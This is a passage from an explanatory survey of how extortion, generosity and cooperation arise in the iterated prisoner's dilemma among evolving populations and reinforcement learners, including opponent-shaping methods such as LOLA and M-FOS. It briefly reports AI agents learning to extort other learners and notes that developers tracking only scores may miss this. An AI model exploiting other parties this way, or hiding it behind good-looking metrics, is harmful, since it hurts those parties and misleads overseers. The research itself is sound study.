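Win-Stay, Lose-Shift loses every long match against an extortioner but still replaces extortioners in a large population, whatever its initial share. When extortioners are common, it earns 1.45 against them, more than the 1 they earn against each other. When they are rare, its players earn 3 against each other, more than the 2.36 that extortioners earn against them. Extortioners persist only against unconditional cooperators, with whom they can coexist at 4/9 of the population.

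Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found the same pattern with a related strategy. It holds the other player's average at exactly 2 points instead of fixing the ratio of the surpluses. Against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift it earned about 2.45 points and won every match, but it died out from every starting share they plotted, between 10% and 90%. They also simulated populations of 1,024 agents that all started with this strategy, and the populations evolved away from it through mutation.

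Adami and Hintze found one way for such players to persist, which is to recognise each other and cooperate among themselves. With this ability, their example strategy could displace Always Defect if it started with more than 20% of the population. If its rivals could also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, it had to start with more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents might evolve to imitate the recognition signal.

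Winning individual matches matters more in very small populations, because each player's opponents make up much of its competition. In a population of two, whoever wins the match has the higher score. With the payoffs used here, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift outscores the χ = 3 extortioner in every mixture once there are more than four players. Extortion may still matter in large populations as a passing stage. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners could spread by chance among unconditional defectors, who score the same, and then give way to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. In their simulations, this helped populations escape mutual defection.

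"Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games" found that extortion lasts better between two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, because extortioners in the same population never play each other. When both populations evolved at similar speeds, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved much faster, the hosts came to use extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The microbes did better at first, but because they adapted quickly, they also adapted to the hosts' demands.

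### Generous strategies

The same method can produce a strategy that gives its player the larger share of any loss. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, called such strategies generous. They measure each player's loss as the shortfall from R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and a generous player's loss is a fixed multiple of the other player's. If the multiple is 1.5, one such strategy has the vector (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13). It always cooperates after mutual cooperation or after exploiting the other player, and it occasionally cooperates after the other player defects.

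A generous player never outscores its opponent in a long match. Against the χ = 3 extortioner, the generous player here earns 1.29 points a round to the extortioner's 1.86. But generous players earn 3 from each other, so they displace extortioners for the same reason that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift does. Against Always Defect they earn 0.86 to the defector's 1.57, but they still spread among defectors once they make up more than 1/11 of the population.

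If a population is too generous, selection can favour a newcomer's takeover. Stewart and Plotkin calculated the limit for a generous population of N players, assuming that payoffs have only a weak effect on who is copied. To prevent selection from favouring any newcomer's takeover, the multiple must be no more than (2N − 1)/(N + 1), which is about 1.86 for 20 players and approaches 2 in large populations.

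Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations that could adopt any memory-one strategy, following each until ten million mutations had taken over. Except when populations were very small, they spent over 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Because these strategies occupy a very small region of the strategy space, this doesn't mean that populations were generous most of the time. Hilbe and colleagues had found strategies like Win-Stay, Lose-Shift to be the most successful. Stewart and Plotkin found strategies that could replace Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, but which strategy did best depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available.

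Generous players can also make extortion unprofitable within a single match. Against the generous player above, an extortioner earns less as it demands more, falling from 3 points at χ = 1 to 2 at χ = 2 and 1.86 at χ = 3. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) calls strategies "unbending" if they make a fair split the extortioner's best choice. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), one such strategy, found by a machine-learning search, kept an almost constant share of the population as the extortioners' demands rose. Unbending players can't force an extortioner to be fair, but they give an adaptive extortioner a reason to reduce its demands.

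### How people respond to extortion

People often refuse to give in to extortion, even when refusing costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing what kind of opponent they faced. The programs were either extortionate or generous, and both kinds rewarded full cooperation. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones.

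The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, in the same proportions as the payoffs used here. In points, the χ = 3 program averaged 1.92 a round, well below the 3.73 it would have earned from a fully cooperative opponent. The generous programs averaged about 2.36. When a student cooperated with the χ = 3 program in 10% fewer rounds, the student earned about 1.1 cents less a round and the program earned 2.9 cents less. More than half of the students said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

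Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had too little time to learn, or were reacting to what they thought was another person. They tested 256 students with the χ = 3 program and a generous one, varying the number of rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer. When students knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round, compared with 2.26 for the generous one. Students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the other three conditions, the extortionate program did not earn more than the generous one.

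Neither a long match nor knowing that the opponent was a computer was enough by itself. This fits Press and Dyson's distinction fairly well, because there is little point in trying to discipline a program that won't change. But people may also care less about being treated fairly by a machine, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

People sometimes try extortion themselves when they play each other in experiments. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), some pairs played for a €10 bonus that a player could win by earning at least 10% more than their partner. Extortion-like play appeared in these pairs, while the pairs without a bonus included generous players but no clear extortioners. The extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated, and their strategy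 paid off only because of the bonus. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts caused cooperation to break down.

### What this means for learning agents

An independent learner adjusts its play to its own rewards and treats the other agent as part of its environment. Press and Dyson expected this kind of opponent to give in to extortion. Suppose one haulage firm runs the fixed χ = 3 strategy, while the other retrains its agent every night to earn more points. If the second agent learns well, it moves towards always sending accurate reports. Its developers see its score rise from 1 to 1.91 and may think that training is going well, unless they also see that the other firm scores 3.73.

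*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents trained with M-FOS, a method in which an agent learns to influence how its opponent learns, discovered extortion without developers programming it. A reward for an agent's lead over its opponent, like the bonus in Becks and Milinski's experiment, would also favour extortion more than a reward for the agent's own points.

The second firm could protect itself by fixing its agent to Tit for Tat, which would hold the extortioner to 1 point a round. The second firm would also earn only 1. As long as the first firm kept its strategy, both would earn less than if the second gave in. If both agents keep learning, neither has the fixed strategy that extortion requires, and the outcome depends on how each agent's learning affects the other's.

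## Do independent reinforcement learners learn to cooperate?

Two independent learners each adjust to their own rewards, and this changes what the other should do. Most research on this case uses Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 and that is simple enough to follow by hand.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps a table with one number for each move in each situation, or state. The number Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the total discounted payoff it will get if it makes move a in state s and then plays as well as it can. After every round the agent updates a single entry, the one for the move it has just made:

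new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + δ × highest Q in the next state).

Here r is the payoff from the round, and δ is the weight on the next round. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one round moves the estimate.

Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, and a haulage agent's table gives 20 for an accurate report after a day of mutual cooperation. Both agents report accurately again, so the agent earns 3 points and returns to the same state. If 20 is still the highest entry for that state, the updated estimate is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 20.1. If both agents keep cooperating, the entry climbs towards 30, where further updates would leave it unchanged because 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.

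Q-learners also explore, because an agent that always chose the move with the highest entry in its table might never discover that another move had become better. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a move at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest entry. Under the Boltzmann rule, the larger the gap between the two entries, the less often it picks the move with the lower one.

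In a fixed environment, the entries converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every move in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) explains that an environment containing other learners is not fixed, because they can change their behaviour as they adapt.

### Learners without memory

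The simplest Q-learner doesn't remember the previous round, so its table has two entries. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1. Defecting therefore always earns q + 1 more points on average. δ doesn't affect this comparison, because the next state is the same after either move.

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin connected this kind of learning to evolution in 1997. They studied a rule without a value table, in which a learner makes a move more probable after using it, in proportion to the payoff it brought. Let p be the learner's probability of cooperating and θ a small step size, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Cooperating for a payoff u raises p by θu(1 − p), and defecting for a payoff u lowers it by θup. The expected change in p is therefore

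θp(1 − p) × (average payoff from cooperating − average payoff from defecting).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies, with a probability in place of a population share. Börgers and Sarin proved that as the steps get smaller, the learner's path over any fixed stretch of time approaches that of the replicator dynamics. In the one-round game, cooperating always earns less than defecting, so both learners drift towards defection.

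The same link can favour cooperation if each learner chooses between whole strategies before every repeated game. If the choices are Tit for Tat and Always Defect, the threshold of 1/17 from the evolutionary model carries over, and two learners that both start above it drift towards Tit for Tat. In 2011, Tobias Galla studied learners of this kind with Always Cooperate as a third option, and found that random fluctuations can produce cycles between cooperation and defection.

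Unlike Börgers and Sarin's rule, Q-learning leaves the entry for an untried move unchanged, however out of date it is. This can produce cooperation even without memory. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, analysed the extreme case in which exploration is very rare and α is 1, so each entry is the last payoff from that move.

Under mutual defection, both agents' tables typically give 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If one agent tries cooperating alone, it gets 0 and goes back to defecting. If both happen to try it in the same round, they get 3 each and keep cooperating, since their tables still give only 1 for defecting. When one of them then tries defecting, it gets 5, its partner gets 0, and within a few rounds both are defecting again.

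It therefore takes one exploratory move to end cooperation and two simultaneous ones to start it. The Boltzmann rule makes a move less likely the further its entry is below the best one. The move that ends cooperation has an entry R − P below the best, and each of the two that start it has an entry P − S below. Waltman and Kaymak proved that the agents converge to cooperation if R − P > 2(P − S), and to defection if the inequality is reversed. At the payoffs used here both sides equal 2, so neither condition holds, but if R were raised to 3.5, the agents would converge to cooperation.

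Under the ε-greedy rule the size of the gap makes no difference, so two simultaneous exploratory moves are far rarer than one, and defection prevails. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves a similar result for a broader class of exploration rules, under which memoryless Q-learners that keep exploring a little end up at the one-round equilibrium. The paper attributes the cooperation in earlier simulations to insufficient learning. Arthur Dolgopolov (2024) analyzed memoryless learners that gradually stop exploring and found that the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether they cooperate or defect.

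A memoryless agent can't make its next move depend on what its partner just did, so this kind of cooperation is not reciprocity, and the agent has no way to deter defection.

### What one remembered round makes learnable

Remembering the last round lets an agent learn how its partner reacts. The agent then has four states, one for each possible outcome of that round, and eight entries in its table. Against Tit for Tat at δ = 0.9, the best plan is constant cooperation, worth 30 points, as shown earlier. Tit for Tat's next move depends only on the learner's last move, so the eight entries in a fully trained table take only four distinct values.

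| Learner's last move | Value of cooperating now | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 30 | 29.3 |
| Defected | 27 | 25.3 |

Each value is based on the best possible play from the next round on. Defecting once and then restoring cooperation lowers the total by only 0.7 points, so the learner needs fairly accurate estimates to recognize that defecting is worse.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran an early and influential study of independent reinforcement learners. They varied how much history the agents saw, how long they explored, and whether they stored values in a table or a neural network. Every agent learned to play optimally against Tit for Tat, but all of them had difficulty against another Q-learner. Agents that saw longer histories, used tables and explored for longer did best, while those without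 memory always learned to defect, according to Waltman and Kaymak.

The table of values suggests one reason for the difference. Cooperating is the better move in both rows, so the agent has learned to cooperate unconditionally from playing Tit for Tat. If the Tit for Tat player were also a learner, it would now be facing Always Cooperate and would soon find that defecting every round is worth 50 points. Two learners therefore can't settle on Tit for Tat while they are still testing all their options, even though an agent learns to cooperate well against a fixed Tit for Tat player.

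### Why two learners often settle on defection

If both agents' Q-tables stop changing, each agent faces a fixed opponent. If it has explored enough, it must be playing a best reply, so the pair must be in equilibrium. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) explain in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners that remember one round and play the same strategy can be in equilibrium with only three strategies: Always Defect, Grim Trigger, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

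Two agents that both play Always Defect find it hard to switch to cooperation. An agent that cooperates alone loses a point and gets nothing in return, while its partner gets 5 points for defecting, which reinforces the partner's defection.

To learn to cooperate, the agents would need to try it at the same time, and they seldom do. If each moves at random in 10% of rounds, each cooperates by accident in 5%, so both do it in 1 round out of 400. Even then, defecting still has the higher value in both agents' tables for the round after mutual cooperation, and the agents have to cooperate by accident together many times to change that.

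Grim Trigger is an equilibrium at δ = 0.9 when neither agent explores, but it rarely sustains cooperation when they do. At the same 10% exploration, two Grim Trigger players with one round of memory would both cooperate in about 2.5% of rounds. Two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players would both cooperate in about 82%, because they recover from an accidental defection within two rounds.

Learners that keep exploring can therefore cooperate for long only by using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. As shown earlier, that strategy isn't an equilibrium at the payoffs used here for any δ below 1, so two haulage agents that remember only the previous day and never stop exploring have no stable way to cooperate.

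### How learners reach Win-Stay, Lose-Shift

Bertrand and colleagues proved that, with more generous payoffs, Q-learners can move from Always Defect to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Their proof requires a small learning rate, little or no exploration, "optimistic" initial values that overstate what some moves will earn, and a δ above (T − R)/(R − P), the threshold for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. It also assumes self-play, in which both players read their moves from one shared table.

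Suppose R is 3.5, which lowers the threshold to 0.6, while δ stays at 0.9 and there is no exploration. The table starts with these entries and also lists defection as the action to take after any round in which only one player defected.

| After | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | 15 | 20 |
| Mutual cooperation | 30 | 32 |

Both players begin by defecting. They earn 1 point a round, so the entry of 20 falls towards 10. Once it drops below 15, cooperating looks better after mutual defection, and both players try it.

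They now earn 3.5 points, but defecting still has the higher value in the table after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The entry of 32 falls towards about 21.8, the value of defecting in this cycle. Once it drops below 30, the players also cooperate after mutual cooperation. This strategy is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, and they keep playing it.

This result depends largely on the players sharing a table. After any round in which both made the same move, their next moves also match, so neither cooperates while the other defects. Two firms that train separate agents can't count on their moves matching in this way.

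Bertrand and colleagues set δ at 0.6 in their experiments. Mutual cooperation was worth 1.6 points more than mutual defection, while defecting on a cooperator gained only 0.2. Both differences are 2 in the haulage example, so cooperation is much easier to learn in their game. Even so, the learners never reached it when exploration was as high as 20%. After training against a random opponent, a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, also learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in self-play.

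Chance plays a larger part when each agent has its own Q-table. Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn reported in 2023 that random fluctuations in learning roughly doubled the final rate of cooperation between two Q-learners with one round of memory, to as much as 80%. They compared ordinary learners with versions that average over many rounds before each update, which removes most of the randomness. The high rates required a high δ, a low learning rate and little exploration. Bertrand and colleagues write that the agents in this study switched among several strategies but mostly played Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

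Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, give a rule for when fluctuations favour cooperation. Their agents never stop exploring, so no strategy lasts forever, and Meylahn and Schäfer measure cooperation as the share of time the agents spend in cooperative strategies. An agent abandons a strategy when chance reverses the order of two entries in its Q-table, which is most likely in the state where the entries are closest. The rule therefore compares the smallest gap under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift with the smallest gap under Always Defect.

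Without exploration, the gap is P − S under Always Defect and δ(R − P) − (T − R) under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. At δ = 0.9, changing R while keeping the other payoffs fixed makes a large difference.

| R | Smallest gap, Always Defect | Smallest gap, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.7 |

At R = 3 the gap is negative because Win-Stay, Lose-Shift isn't an equilibrium. At R = 3.5 it is one, but chance moves the agents out of it more easily than out of Always Defect, so the rule predicts that they will spend more time defecting than cooperating. The rule favours cooperation only at R = 4. Exploration makes the condition stricter. If the agents explore in 10% of rounds and δ is 0.85, R has to be about 4 to meet it.

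Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten different starting tables for each and 200 million rounds per run. Its predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on macro F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. The rule ignores some features of the learning process, and it became less accurate as δ rose towards 0.85, the highest value they used. An earlier simulation study, *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), also found that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation. Cooperation emerged under narrower conditions than those implied by the theory of stochastic stability, which concerns the outcomes that persist when random shocks become very rare.

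### Does more exploration help?

Sandholm and Crites found that agents with longer exploration schedules did better, while Bertrand and colleagues found that exploration destroyed cooperation. These findings are compatible because an agent that explores for longer at the start of training and then stops can learn how its partner reacts, whereas an agent that never stops exploring keeps disrupting their cooperation.

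Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, varied exploration in this sense. Their Q-learners explored less as training went on. Training ended once neither agent had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R at 32, 40 or 48, and δ ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

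In the baseline, an agent would try each entry about 20 times on average purely by chance. Cooperation generally rose with R and δ but never exceeded 60%. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, the agents cooperated in only 0.35% of rounds, compared with about 60% for people in laboratory experiments.

Kasberger and colleagues then raised the expected number of chance visits to 1,000. Their comparisons with the human players imply the following changes in the agents' cooperation, in percentage points.

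| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.90 | −9 | −20 | +15 |
| δ = 0.95 | −30 | +29 | +31 |

More thorough exploration seems to help agents find whatever the game rewards. Where cooperation is hard to sustain, they find the advantages of defecting, so some of the cooperation in the baseline probably came from agents that hadn't explored enough. At δ = 0.95 with R at 40 or 48, the more exploratory agents cooperated slightly more than people did.

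Meylahn and Schäfer's rule predicts defection at R = 40 for any δ. The rule is for agents that never stop exploring, and the result at δ = 0.95 suggests that it doesn't apply to agents that eventually stop. Some economists see fading exploration as a weakness of this research, because it can preserve cooperation that further exploration would have ended. Meylahn and Schäfer also argue that deployed algorithms may need to keep exploring because their environment changes.

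Exploration also reduced cooperation in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agents all used a single deep Q-network. The more they explored in training, the less they cooperated in a later test with learning switched off. Changing the network's size, the discount, the optimiser or the store of past experience didn't restore the high cooperation seen with weak exploration. Exploration may have a different effect in games whose payoffs change in response to the players' moves. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) argues that it can increase cooperation in such games, partly because it keeps learning from becoming chaotic.

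### Why the results differ

The main studies make different assumptions about the learners, and most of their disagreements come from these.

| Study | Memory | Exploration | Initial values | δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltman and Kaymak | None | Very rare, Boltzmann | No lasting effect | Irrelevant | Cooperation if R − P > 2(P − S) |
| *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* | None | Small but permanent | No lasting effect | Irrelevant | Defection |
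| Bertrand and colleagues | One round, shared table | None or little | Optimistic | Above (T − R)/(R − P) | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | One round, separate tables | Constant, 10% to 20% | Ten varied starts | 0.55 to 0.85 | Depends mainly on payoffs and δ |
| Kasberger and colleagues | One to three rounds, separate tables | Fades out | Low | 0.5 to 0.95 | At most 60% cooperation in the baseline |

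Bertrand and colleagues' learners explore so little that their initial values determine which moves they ever try, and therefore decide the outcome. In most of Meylahn and Schäfer's main simulations, learners with different initial values ended up dividing their time in much the same way. With slower learning and less exploration, the initial values could still matter after 200 million rounds.

Cooperation also depends on the update rule. Kasberger and colleagues cite work by Boczoń and others in which Q-learners cooperated less when they also updated their value estimates for moves they hadn't made. This fits Waltman and Kaymak's analysis, in which cooperation lasts only while the value estimate for defecting is out of date.

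Agents that have learned different strategies can also have the same overall cooperation rate. Some of Kasberger and colleagues' agents cooperated only in rounds that followed mutual defection, a strategy that Bertrand and colleagues' learners adopt before they learn Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Two agents that keep using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At the haulage payoffs they would average 2 points a round, and a developer who looked only at the average might mistake them for agents that cooperate at random half the time.

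These learners are also slow. Haulage agents that exchanged one report a day would take more than half a million years to play 200 million rounds, so their developers would have to train them in simulation, against a stand-in for the other firm's agent. The choice of stand-in affects what they learn. When Kasberger and colleagues kept the same two agents together throughout training, the agents hardly ever learned Grim Trigger. When they regularly rematched agents within larger groups, Grim Trigger became common and the alternating strategy disappeared, but the agents still cooperated less than people do.

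## What happens when agents take account of each other's learning?

Independent learners ignore how their own behaviour affects what their partners learn. Opponent shaping means choosing behaviour to influence that learning. The fixed extortion strategy does this crudely, by making cooperation the most profitable thing for an opponent to learn. The agents in this section keep learning while they shape each other.

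### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping to reinforcement learning with a method they called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An independent learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to raise

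V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the step that agent 2 would take next if it were an independent learner with step size η. This step depends on θ₁, because agent 1's behaviour affects what pays for agent 2. If each agent has one parameter, agent 1 moves in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The part before the plus sign is ordinary learning. In the extra term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains if agent 2 changes its policy. The other derivative measures how much a change in agent 1's policy would strengthen agent 2's incentive to change its own policy in that way.

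In the haulage example, suppose agent B reports accurately on a random half of days. Agent A reports accurately with probability 0.5 + θ₁ after an accurate report from B, and 0.5 − θ₁ after a vague one. Whatever θ₁ is, A is accurate half the time and both agents average 2.25 points a day over a long game. A therefore has no reason to react to B's reports under ordinary learning. The table shows what happens if B becomes accurate on 60% of days.

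| A's chance of an accurate report after an accurate or a vague one | Change in B's payoff | Change in A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or 50% | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| 75% or 25% | +0.02 | +0.27 |
| 100% or 0% (Tit for Tat) | +0.19 | +0.19 |

If A doesn't react, B loses points by being accurate and learns to be vague. If A reacts strongly, B learns to be accurate, and A gains from this in every row. In the first row, the ordinary term is zero and the extra term is 3.5 × 7 × η, so a LOLA agent starts to reciprocate. It does this because reciprocating changes what its partner learns, not because the method includes a goal of fairness.

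In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents' play matched Tit for Tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the independent learners. These agents could calculate the derivatives exactly, and when they had to estimate them from sampled games, the LOLA agents' average fell to −1.17.

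An agent also had a selfish reason to adopt LOLA. Switching to LOLA raised its payoff from −1.99 to −1.28 against an independent learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. A more elaborate version, which assumed that its opponent was using LOLA, earned only −1.17 against a LOLA agent.

### LOLA's weaknesses and its successors

LOLA needs the opponent's parameters and payoffs, which a competitor would rarely reveal. Foerster and colleagues also tried fitting a model to the opponent's observed moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. The share fell to about 60% with fitted models, while independent learners took coins regardless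 of colour.

Another problem arises when both agents use LOLA, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. If each instead assumes that the other uses LOLA, both are still wrong, because each is now reasoning one level above LOLA. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adds that LOLA depends on noisy estimates of second derivatives and considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

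Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Chris Lu and colleagues published in 2022, treats the whole learning process as a larger game in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next match. The opponent updates its own policy between matches, and M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most over many matches. It needs no formula for the opponent's learning, and it can give up points early to gain more later. However, in simple matrix games like this one, it has to observe both players' policies, and the larger game becomes unwieldy when those policies are neural networks with many parameters.

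*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) models how the opponent chooses moves instead of modelling its learning steps. It assumes that the opponent picks each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the move's expected total payoff to the opponent. A move worth one point more is then about 2.7 times as likely. If a LOQA agent defects more often after the opponent's defections, defecting becomes less valuable to the opponent, and the agent can calculate how much this will change the opponent's play. LOQA agents learned a policy similar to Tit for Tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. In the Coin Game they took two hours, compared with eight for POLA, a refinement of LOLA.

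Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in the ordinary learning rule. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average expectation in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more probable if its advantage is positive. In the form that Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use, Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

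A₁(t) + βδ × A₂(t) × [δA₁(t − 1) + δ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets shows how well agent 1 has been doing recently.

Suppose β is 1 and δ is 0.9, and on the second day an accurate report has an advantage of −0.5 for its sender and +2 for the receiver. If the sender's first day went one point better than expected, the total is −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.12, so training makes the accurate report more probable. If the first day went one point worse than expected, the total is −2.12, and training makes it less probable. The agent learns to help a partner only when its own earlier results have been good.

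These methods may be less reliable than their original results suggest. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced LOQA's result in the iterated prisoner's dilemma in one of three runs with the published settings and none of three with the settings in the released code. They couldn't reproduce Advantage Alignment's result in any of six runs, though they had to rebuild that experiment because its code was not public.

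### Learning from varied opponents

The methods so far either build in assumptions about how the other agent learns or give one agent a special role as the shaper. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a paper from Google, does neither. Its agents were small recurrent neural networks that chose each move using the full history of a 100-round game. In training, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against memory-one players whose probabilities of cooperating were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

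The agents were trained with two algorithms. One was A2C, a standard method for independent learners. The other used a sequence model to predict how games continue. Before each move, an agent trained this way used its predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, then made the more valuable move somewhat more likely. With both algorithms, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other.

The researchers then removed the random players, and the learning agents ended in mutual defection. The agents also ended in mutual defection when the researchers kept the random players but labelled every opponent. The label gave a memory-one player's exact probabilities or marked the opponent as another learner.

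The labelled agents still played half their games against random players, so meeting some reciprocators in training isn't enough to produce cooperation. The difference is that an agent with labels doesn't need to work out its opponent's strategy during the game. It can learn one response for each known strategy and a separate one for other learners. When it plays other learners, it is then in much the same position as the independent learners of the previous section.

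Equilibrium theory doesn't explain the cooperation. All games lasted exactly 100 rounds, so backward induction would lead to defection throughout. The researchers used a fixed length for convenience and expected such small networks to play roughly as they would in an endless game. More capable agents might learn to exploit the known ending.

### How mutual extortion could lead to cooperation

The researchers explain the result with a mechanism that Alexander Meulemans and colleagues had described in 2025 for agents with separate learning and shaping roles. An agent learns to adapt during a game by playing varied opponents. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, so other learners start to extort it. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation by trying to extort it. The researchers tested each step of this mechanism separately, mainly with the agents that predict how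 games continue.

To test whether training against varied opponents teaches an agent to adapt, researchers trained one only against random memory-one players, then tested it against particular fixed strategies. The agent learned in context and soon settled on the best reply to each strategy within a single game.

They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the points by making cooperation the frozen agent's best available response. The extorted agent in the earlier haulage example adapted through nightly retraining, but this one adapted during the game, so freezing its weights didn't protect it.

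The new agent earned about 0.9 points a round in this test, slightly less than the 1 point each player gets from mutual cooperation at these payoffs. With A2C, the corresponding agent earned about 1.25, but its play followed an irregular pattern. It may have found weaknesses peculiar to its opponent, which would make the result weaker evidence for extortion as a general mechanism.

Next, the researchers let two of the extortioners play each other and continue learning. Within a game, each got the other to cooperate more, and training then made both more cooperative from one game to the next. This looks surprising because, as shown earlier, two players with fixed χ = 3 strategies defect against each other forever.

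An extortioner's opponent earns more whenever the two players' total rises. At the haulage payoffs, that total is 2 points for mutual defection and 5 or 6 for every other outcome, so when both players are learning, both have an incentive to get out of mutual defection. This explains why they start to cooperate, but it doesn't prove that they will reach full cooperation.

This last link was weaker with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random starting point. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

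In games from early in the mixed training, the learners tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more later in the game. They mostly defected against memory-one players that did not behave like Tit for Tat. This fits the proposed mechanism and shows that the agents cooperate only with opponents who make it worthwhile and exploit the rest.

### Learning the learning rule

Q-learning and LOLA use update rules that researchers wrote by hand. Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network to be the update rule, in a method they called DUOS. A DUOS agent plays a memory-one strategy for a match of 20 rounds. The network then receives the agent's own payoff table and a summary of its experience, including how often each outcome occurred, how the opponent moved afterwards and the agent's payoffs in the match. The network calculates how much to change the agent's chance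 of cooperating after each outcome. It has no access to the opponent's parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

Lee and colleagues scored the rule by the agent's average payoff over a "lifetime" of 100 matches, which the agent began with a random strategy. In training, they gave 40% of the weight to play against copies of the rule, 40% to independent learners, and 10% each to opponents that almost always cooperated and opponents that almost always defected. Later they added opponents trained to exploit the current rule, along with fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat.

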